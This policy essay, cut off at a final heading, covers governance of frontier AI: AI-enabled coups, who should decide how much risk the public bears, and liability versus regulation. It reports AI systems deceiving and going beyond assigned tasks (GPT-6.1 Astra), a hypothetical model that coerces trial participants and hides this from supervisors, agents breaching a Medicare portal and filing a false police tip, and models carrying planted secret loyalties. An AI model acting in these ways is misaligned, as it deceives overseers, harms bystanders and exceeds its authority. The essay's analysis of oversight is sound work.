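*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power would lead to harm and why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

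Competition is one of those corrections, and in late 2026 no developer appeared to have a long lead over its closest rivals. Davidson agrees that competition helps a great deal, and told AXRP that even two independent developers could provide much of the protection. Each company's AI could inspect the other's for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's model control a robot while the other's had the power to shut the robot down.

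But the gap between developers may widen. Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. Comparisons of public models reveal little about the models companies keep for internal use. Competition between developers also would not stop a president who openly ordered the military's robots to obey him.

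Armies and courts can also stop a seizure of power, and both still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup could happen in an established democracy today. But Forethought's argument is about what happens after AI replaces those people, so the objection mostly affects when a coup could happen. Democracies should get some warning, because a government cannot replace its soldiers overnight. However, someone could build a secret loyalty into the models years before any army buys robots, so Forethought warns that even careful checks at the time of purchase might come too late.

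Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that an executive who got a model to deceive everyone else would have to worry that it was deceiving the executive too. He supposed a one-in-twenty chance of this and asked why someone with a comfortable life would risk it. Davidson answered that companies may well deploy models despite similar worries, and that planting a loyalty in a model would not necessarily make it more likely to betray its maker. But he conceded that a plotter would need to get the model into the army faster than competitors could, so fear of losing control would deter plotters somewhat.

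The argument applies most strongly to heads of state. A company has to keep its plot secret for years, while a president can demand obedient AI in public and claim a legal right to it. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. The more realistic danger of private control may therefore be a chief executive who supplies obedient AI to an ambitious president, rather than one who seizes power directly. Whether even a well-meaning executive should hold so much power is a separate question about legitimacy.

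It also means that a remedy that makes it harder for one group to seize power can make it easier for another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government supervision of AI companies might prevent a company coup but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits could have a similar effect. A well-intentioned company might secretly build in a way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, and a good audit would reveal it. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested more cynically that leaders might "mitigate" the risk by putting their own allies in charge of the AI companies.

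Other readers there asked whether preventing a human coup might be a mistake if it raised the risk of an AI takeover, which they considered much worse. The authors' side replied that it depends on the measure. More audits of models, for example, would reduce both risks, while some other measures might reduce one but increase the other.

### The remedies and the bills

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. First, rules would require models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty, and would prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Second, developers would enforce the rules with audits for secret loyalties and security that applies even to senior executives. Third, several parties would share access to powerful models, including employees, auditors, the legislature and the executive.

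All of these have drawbacks. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that spreading powerful abilities widely creates risks of its own. Forethought agrees about military abilities, which it would not share widely, and hacking abilities, which it would give first to the people who defend critical systems. On strict obedience to the law, Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal, and Davidson agreed that law-abiding AI systems might make some desirable changes impossible.

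The bills only partly match these proposals. The outside audits and evaluations in the Illinois bill, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act come closest. But an audit for secret loyalties is a specific search that needs deep access to a model's training data and code. A general duty to assess catastrophic risk would seem to require that search only if a secret loyalty could cause the kind of harm the law defines. The FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting unauthorised access to weights does little about a chief executive whose access is authorised.

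None of the bills' main provisions would share powerful models among political parties and branches of government, although evaluators would need some access to do their work. Duties on developers also would not create the proposed rules that would most restrain a president, such as requiring the government to buy military AI from several suppliers and divide command over it. Some general safety measures would still help indirectly. Davidson told AXRP that transparency, testing and whistleblower protection would together reduce the risk of a coup a fair amount.

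The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe is a more basic problem, because it uses thresholds for casualties and property damage. Suppose Reeves ran a private company that sold AI to the military. If his robots surrounded the White House and nobody resisted, he could take over the country without reaching either threshold.

A bloody coup might not qualify either, because the model must also be involved in one of the ways the bill lists. Robots that secretly obeyed Reeves would probably count, since they would have escaped the control of their user, the military. The case of the chief executive with the drone army is less clear, because drones are not on the bill's weapons list and the company is both the developer and the user, so its AI has not escaped anyone's control. The attack might count if the drones killed people "without meaningful human oversight", but the chief executive could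 be overseeing them closely. A coup that relied on hacking would fit more easily, because the bill's weapons list includes cyber weapons.

The bill's exclusion for lawful federal activity could cover a president who gained control of the army's robots by legal means. The slower routes to power that Hadshar describes would fall outside the definition because they involve no single incident.

The European rules and the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar are broader. The European definition covers violations of fundamental rights, which a seizure of power would almost certainly involve, and the ban names the overthrow of the American government. But the ban would probably not cover simpler military robots that just follow orders, and Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup with those alone.

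## Who should decide how much risk the public bears?

The argument from legitimacy holds that people exposed to a grave risk should have some say over it, so a company that sets the risk alone wrongs them even if it chooses carefully and nothing goes wrong. This argument applies even though most people who run AI companies will never attempt a coup and many worry sincerely about the dangers of their products.

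Suppose a developer's engineers estimate, honestly and competently, that releasing a new model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people, an expected loss of a thousand lives. The model might also save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. The chief executive weighs the two and decides to release the model, and may be right. But the people who might die had no part in the decision, and the chief executive stands to make a great deal of money from it. Their complaint is about who decided, so a more accurate estimate would not resolve it.

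Giving people "some say" over the risks they bear cannot mean giving each person a veto. Anyone who drives a car exposes strangers to a small risk, and if every stranger could refuse, nobody could drive. The say therefore has to be collective, usually through a legislature or a regulator that answers to one. But a decision by Congress would leave out most of the people at risk, a difficulty that American advocates seldom discuss. An epidemic would not stop at the border, and only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Congress still represents far more of those at risk than a company's management does, but the argument leads towards international rules.

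### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An organisation is accountable to somebody if it must explain and justify its conduct to them, they can question it and pass judgement, and it may face consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has explained some of its conduct, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense unless someone can act on what the report reveals.

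Several groups can already hold a developer to account in some way:

| Who | Can they demand an explanation? | What do they judge? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Yes, mainly about the company's finances | Mostly whether the company makes money | Sell their shares, replace directors, sue |
| The board | Yes, from any executive | The company's interests, and sometimes a stated public purpose | Dismiss the chief executive |
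| Customers | Only if their contract allows it | Whether the product suits them | Buy from someone else |
| Courts | Yes, once somebody brings a case | Whether the company broke a legal duty | Award damages, forbid conduct |
| Regulators | Yes, where a law gives them the power | Whether the company obeyed that law | Impose whatever penalties the law provides |

The people with the most power over a developer mostly have interests other than the public's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to. A board can also lose a dispute with the executive it supervises. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days, the company had agreed that he would return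 and that three of the four directors who had removed him would leave the board.

Customers at least get something in return for the risk and can cancel their subscriptions. A bystander has nothing to cancel.

Regulators come closest to acting for everyone, and their powers are recent. The three state laws described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) mostly strengthen the duty to explain. At the federal level, six companies signed commitments at the White House in September 2026 that the participants called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors and set January dates for reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*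 (2026). Good auditors may ask hard questions, but if they report to the board, their work does not in itself give the public any right to answers.

The government has not always been open either. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. Without seeing the framework, outsiders could not judge whether a model had passed a reasonable test.

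### Unchecked power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the best-known reason to object to power that nobody has yet abused. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master is in a good mood, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch for signs of displeasure. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree. He calls this condition domination, in which one person can interfere in another's choices at will without being forced to consider the other's interests. A kinder master would not solve this problem, because the slave needs a check on the master that does not depend on the master's character.

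Pettit's theory supports limits on an AI developer's deliberate power better than it supports rules about accidents. A chief executive who could shut down a country's power grid at will would dominate the people who rely on it, however unlikely he was to do it. Releasing a model that might cause an accident is a less obvious case, because Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is more or less intentional. Advocates can answer that the developer takes the risk deliberately even though it does not intend the harm. John Oberdiek argues similarly in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing someone to a risk already takes away some of their safe options. However, a person whose chance of dying rises by one in a million can still do almost everything they could before.

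Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) is about the power companies have over their employees. She uses "government" for any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. One of her examples is shops that make staff wait, unpaid, while managers search their bags.

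An AI developer gives orders to its employees and sets rules for its customers, but it does not give orders to the general public. Anderson's account therefore applies most directly to an engineer who wants to warn outsiders about a dangerous model and fears losing her job. Anderson's complaint about standing also applies to the public. Tyler Cowen, an economist who replied to Anderson in the same book, gave the usual defence of employers, that companies compete for workers, who can leave a bad employer. That defence applies less well to the public, because nobody can leave the population that an epidemic threatens.

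Seth Lazar has written about the power companies exercise through algorithms, such as when a social network decides which posts people see. In *Power and AI* he separates three things that need justifying: what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and whether that holder is the right one to have it. A company might use its power properly and for a good purpose, and still lack the authority to decide.

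Developers plainly exercise some power of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. A security researcher who hits one of those limits sees only a refusal from a program, but that refusal enforces a company policy. When executives decide whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is acceptable, however, they are not governing anyone through an algorithm. Lazar's question about who has the authority still applies to them, but his detailed account of algorithmic power adds little.

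### Who chose the users of Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to give the public access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills had jumped ahead of the trend. It selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access.

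The decision affected nearly everyone who uses a computer, because Anthropic had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Organisations with the model could start repairing their systems before attackers had a similar model, while others had to wait or rely on their suppliers. All eleven named partners were American. Industries such as power, water and healthcare had little representation until 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

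Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how much harm an attack could cause is sensible when places are scarce, but it favours a large software supplier over, say, a small hospital with unusual old equipment. Reasonable people could have drawn up a different list, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need tools like these.

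**Who was consulted?** Anthropic talked to American officials about Mythos before announcing it, but federal agencies that wanted to use the model had to ask the company. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms, while the office that coordinates federal agencies told those agencies it was looking into the matter. Neither the wider public nor the companies that Anthropic left out had a formal role.

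The negotiations were awkward because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Many people who dislike private control of AI would approve of that refusal, which shows that a company's ability to refuse can protect the public from its own government.

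Anthropic's management could have changed the list of organisations with access to Mythos at any time. Officials could put pressure on the company, and in late April they did. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that they worried about misuse and feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that "compute is not a constraint". The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, so the government was competing for access as a customer while also guarding the public interest. About five weeks later, Anthropic made a larger expansion after what it called close collaboration with the government and others.

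The government then went beyond objecting. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company believed that officials were reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls and approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

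In Bovens's terms, Anthropic gave a public explanation that nobody was responsible for judging, while the government imposed a consequence without publicly explaining it. Withholding Mythos from the public may well have been the right decision. Even the limited release was hard to control. The Next Web reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into the model on the day of the announcement.

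Anthropic has not argued that it should keep these decisions to itself. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In its June statement, it also supported letting the government block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

### What legislators and campaigners argue

The announcement of the Mythos model's hacking abilities helped bring the issue to Congress. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Rep. Lori Trahan cited the announcement as her reason for supporting a federal bill.

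The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act make the argument from legitimacy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She also wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." This is close to Pettit's view, since even a promise the company keeps leaves people dependent on its goodwill. Jacobs's Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put more weight on the duty to explain. She said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems are widely used, and that outsiders should check that work.

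Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They asked Congress to let the government, instead of the companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The signatories included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so support extended beyond groups that specialise in AI.

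Most of the signatories' reasoning, though, was about bad behaviour. They wrote that leading companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. If that is the whole case, a company could answer it by behaving better, but the argument from legitimacy would apply even to a company with a spotless record. The signatories also overstated their case when they wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies follow good practice. State transparency laws and the companies' own reports provide some, even if developers control much of what they disclose.

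### Other risky industries

The most common reply is that private companies such as airlines, chemical manufacturers and carmakers routinely take risks with other people's lives without a public vote.

These companies rarely make the final decision about how much danger is acceptable, however. Boeing designs its own airliners, but under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a failure that would destroy one should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death. Officials chose those numbers under powers that Congress gave them and can take away. The comparison with other dangerous industries therefore supports the advocates more than their opponents.

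Opponents can point to ordinary software, which companies release every day without asking a regulator, even though it sometimes does serious damage. If frontier models were no more dangerous than other programs, the public would have little reason to demand a special say over them. The argument from legitimacy depends on there being a grave risk, so it cannot replace the evidence about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

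### Do elected bodies know enough?

Members of Congress do not know how to test a frontier model, but they can leave that to engineers, who can estimate how likely an accident is. Engineers have no special authority, however, on whether the benefits make that likelihood acceptable.

Dividing the work this way is harder when the engineers cannot reliably estimate the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The aviation standard is useful because engineers can analyse how parts fail and check their analysis against millions of flights. Nobody can currently show that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A legislature could write that number into law, but it could not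 tell whether a developer had met it.

The developer cannot tell either, so this is a poor reason to leave the decision with the company. It better supports modest rules, such as requiring particular tests and an explanation of the results, until the science improves. It also means officials may make mistakes. If Anthropic's account of the June order is right, the government cut off customers around the world over a minor problem. But that account comes from the company that lost the business, and officials may have known things they could not publish. A statute requiring officials to give reasons, at least to a court, would make it easier to find out whether such an order was justified.

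### The power to withhold a model

Developers also have a claim to authority based on what they know. Their staff see a model's abilities before anyone else and may need to restrict access to it immediately. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) calls the strong form of this claim "frontier-provider sovereignty", the view that the company making the most capable models should have privileged authority over them.

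Wang mostly argues against giving AI developers the final decision over what their models do inside other organizations. A developer knows its model well but knows little about the bank or hospital using it, and does not bear most of the consequences when something goes wrong there. Wang calls this "authority without consequence". Suppose an AI agent is about to change a bank's payment system. The bank knows which other systems depend on it and who has to approve the change, and must answer to customers and regulators if payments fail. Wang would therefore give the bank the final decision. Wang also cites Stanford figures showing that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, which makes it harder to justify giving them more authority.

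But Wang makes an exception for catastrophic risk. On whether to release a model at all, "strong provider-side authority is not only defensible but often necessary," because the developer may be the only one to notice the danger in time. This concession is significant coming from a critic, though Wang has a stake in the wider argument. Wang developed a competing system in which the businesses that use AI authorise its actions. Wang also writes little about the public. The bank in the example is at least a customer with a contract, but the people a catastrophe would harm may have no dealings with the developer or the bank.

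Wang's reasoning supports a developer's power to hold a model back, but it does not follow that the developer should be free to release a model whenever it judges the risk acceptable. A law can leave developers free to withhold a model while letting an outside body block its release, so that a dangerous model reaches the public only if both are willing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would work roughly this way, with the Commerce Secretary able to block a release.

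Project Glasswing is harder to fit into such a scheme because Anthropic released Mythos to some organisations while withholding it from others. Each recipient gained a defensive tool that could also be used to attack, and those left out stayed exposed for longer. A developer in that position may need to choose the first users within days, before an outside body has time to study the model. The law could let the developer choose provisionally, then require it to justify the list soon afterwards to someone with the power to change it.

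## Why not rely on company promises, competition and lawsuits?

Developers have reasons to be careful even without a regulator. A serious accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and many of the people in charge want to avoid one. Anyone who thinks those reasons are strong enough will see new safety duties as a needless expense. Advocates of these duties reply that, even if executives mean well, the financial reasons are weakest when the possible harm is largest.

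The standard economic account comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared two ways of making people take care. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Under safety regulation, an authority decides in advance what precautions people must take. Shavell identified four questions that determine which works better:

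1. Does the company or the authority know more about the risk?
2. Could the company pay for all the harm it might do?
3. Would anyone sue it?
4. How much does each system cost to run?

He thought that society mostly chooses sensibly between the two, and that activities posing serious health or environmental hazards ought to face direct rules.

### Applying Shavell's questions to AI

One argument for liability over regulation is that a developer already has the model, the test results and the records of how people use it, while a regulator has to ask for them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell modelled a regulator that cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones. It has to set the same standard for all of them, so the safest companies spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. This problem matters less for frontier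 AI, because officials could study each of the few developers separately.

The developers' own knowledge is also patchy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Sometimes the authority knows more; an intelligence agency, for example, might know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen. In Shavell's model, a rule can then correct for companies' underestimates of the danger.

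Victims often do not sue when the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Suppose a terrorist gets advice from three different models and starts an epidemic. Investigators might never find the conversations, and the victims' families would not know which developer to sue. A break-in by a developer's own agents should be easier to trace, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI itself connected its agents to the intrusion. A company that feared a ruinous lawsuit would have had a reason to keep quiet.

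Even if victims can identify the developer, it may not have to pay. In the encyclopedia article *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell explains that most accident law uses a negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Strict liability, which makes injurers pay however careful they were, applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

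Liability usually costs less to run than regulation because nobody has to do anything until there is an accident, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. Once lawsuits start, however, they are very inefficient. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspecting a handful of AI companies would be cheap compared with the losses at stake, so the more serious drawback of regulation is probably delay, which hurts everyone who would have benefited from a model sooner.

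### A developer that cannot pay

Liability does worst on the question of payment. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of any real model's risk.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that causes $10 trillion of losses, and its developer could pay at most $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion.

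Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of the accident by spending $2 billion on extra testing and security:

| Whose losses count? | Expected loss | Saved by halving the risk | Worth spending $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| The developer's, if someone is certain to sue | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| The developer's, with a 50% chance of a lawsuit | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No |

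A developer that cared only about money would skip the precautions, even though they would save the public two and a half times what they cost.

In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident after that spending, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. But if the company has assets *y* and the chance that someone sues is *q*, it minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The company therefore takes the right amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and it can pay for all the harm.

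A company has no financial reason to limit the size of an accident that would bankrupt it anyway. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would exhaust the developer's assets and any plausible insurance, so killing two million would cost the company no more.

The example overstates how much the developer could pay victims, because much of a young company's value consists of profits that investors expect it to make later, and a disaster would wipe those out. It may also understate how much the developer would spend on safety, since executives face the same dangers as everyone else and have reasons beyond profit to prevent them.

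The argument also applies to fewer harms than advocates sometimes suggest. The developer in the example could pay for $1 billion in damage, the bills' threshold, a thousand times over. For harms closer to that threshold, advocates have to argue instead that suing is difficult or that some harms are irreversible.

In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both rules and lawsuits. A regulator sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Liability helps unless companies can pay so little, or face lawsuits so rarely, that none of them would go beyond the minimum.

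### When rivals are racing

Competition can make products safer for the people who buy them. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for a risky one, as Shavell notes, so a bank will be reluctant to buy an AI agent that might wreck its payment system. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help start an epidemic, since most of the benefit would go to strangers.

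Competition also makes caution more expensive for the developer. If the precautions in the example take three months, and a rival uses that time to win $3 billion of profit the developer would otherwise have made, the precautions cost the developer $5 billion and still save it only half a billion. For society, the precautions are as worthwhile as before, because most of the extra $3 billion has moved from one company to another.

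A developer may conclude that its own restraint is pointless if a rival will release something just as dangerous. This is a good argument about risks such as terrorism, since a terrorist needs only one helpful model and the least careful developer therefore largely determines the risk. It doesn't apply to risks such as a developer's own agents breaking into other companies' computers, which the developer can reduce whatever its rivals do.

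Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Sam Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

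Competition law restricts agreements between companies to hold back their products, so a pact between rival labs has a legal problem that a statute does not. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* warns that an industry-wide deal could face antitrust challenges. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since suggested common rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing agreed thresholds, arguing that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The company did not specify the exact threshold.

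A company that asks for restraint while continuing to race invites suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A call for everyone to slow down can also benefit a company that is already ahead. These suspicions are reasons to rely less on company promises, which strengthens the case for binding rules.

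Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a more serious objection, that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause." An American law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, but not a developer in China. The objection is strongest against a long halt to development. It is weaker against a requirement to test and monitor models, unless compliance takes so long that it amounts to a halt.

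### Could better liability law fix the problem?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, agrees that developers have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes, but he would change tort law, which covers compensation for accidents and other wrongs, before relying on a regulator. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance for developers.

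Weil makes ingenious use of punitive damages. A court cannot collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, so he would have courts charge developers for that risk when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

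Suppose the court decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. Weil would let each participant collect $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

Current law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the actual harm. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks state courts could change these doctrines and that legislatures could do it faster. His original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also discusses putting part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would partly answer the complaint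 that a hundred people would receive an enormous windfall.

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. They worry that courts will move too slowly and that overconfident developers will ignore the danger of lawsuits. Weil would address these worries with compulsory insurance, requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer with its own money at stake would then have to examine a model's safety. A developer without an affordable policy or enough capital of its own could not deploy the model.

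He also has a good argument against relying on a rulebook. Nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe, so no regulator can write rules that would do it. Regulation is good at making companies adopt established precautions, but a company that has followed the rules has little reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, it would keep looking, because it would pay for every accident that a new precaution might have prevented. A negligence rule does not create the same incentive. Shavell makes the related point that courts would find it hard to judge whether a company had done enough research.

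However, punitive damages work only if near misses are common enough. In the illustrative example, the developer's expected liability falls short of society's expected loss by $9 billion. If the release had a 2% chance of leading to a near miss and a lawsuit, the court would have to award $450 billion to make up the difference. If the chance were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the developer could not pay. Punitive damages can close the gap only if a near miss is at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil recognises this weakness, though he sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare.

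An insurer can run out of money too, so no private policy would cover the full $10 trillion. Insurance might still make developers more careful. Shavell explains that liability insurance preserves a company's incentive to be careful when the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. When the insurer cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An AI insurer would therefore need much the same access and testing methods as a regulator.

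Liability also does little to slow the race between AI companies. Weil describes a case in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI releases something dangerous in its hurry to stay ahead. Meta would have contributed to the accident, but no court would make it pay. Weil therefore suggests regulating open-weight models directly, along with antitrust exemptions and international coordination to slow the race. He describes his insurance requirement as a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation, so his disagreement with the advocates is mostly about who should judge a model's safety.

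The idea is still under discussion. Weil presented the framework at Harvard Law School in February 2026, and a House Democrat has floated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### When developers have held back

If money were all that mattered, developers would seldom delay a valuable product for the sake of strangers. They have sometimes done so.

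On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had been testing the model's alignment, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision was probably expensive, since Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

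But a deceptive model is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep it from customers. Withholding it meant giving up something valuable, though the company stayed in the market. It had launched three other models that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

OpenAI had also slowed down in August, after the Hugging Face incident and initial signs that an earlier Astra model might have very dangerous hacking abilities. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to release, and an open-ended hold on its largest planned training run. Altman accepted that the new focus on safety would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’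 AI Development* (2026).

The same episode shows the weakness of promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards, even during development, for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. The company then said the framework was out of date and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later.

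The rewrite may have made the rules stricter, and OpenAI did tighten its security. But the company could change its promise, and judge whether it had kept that promise, without persuading anyone outside. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could reject its safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained in their letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

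### Late warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their own models misbehaving, and not only for the sake of their image. By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

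Some of the people affected learned about the incidents months later. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

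In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic may not have known about the tip for part of that time. If so, a promise to report incidents promptly would not have helped much, because the company needed to monitor its models better.

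Neither incident came close to being a catastrophe. They matter because prompt notice is one of the easiest precautions a developer can take, and both companies had public reputations for caution to protect. A hospital or power company in the same position could have lost two months to repair its systems.

### The resignations

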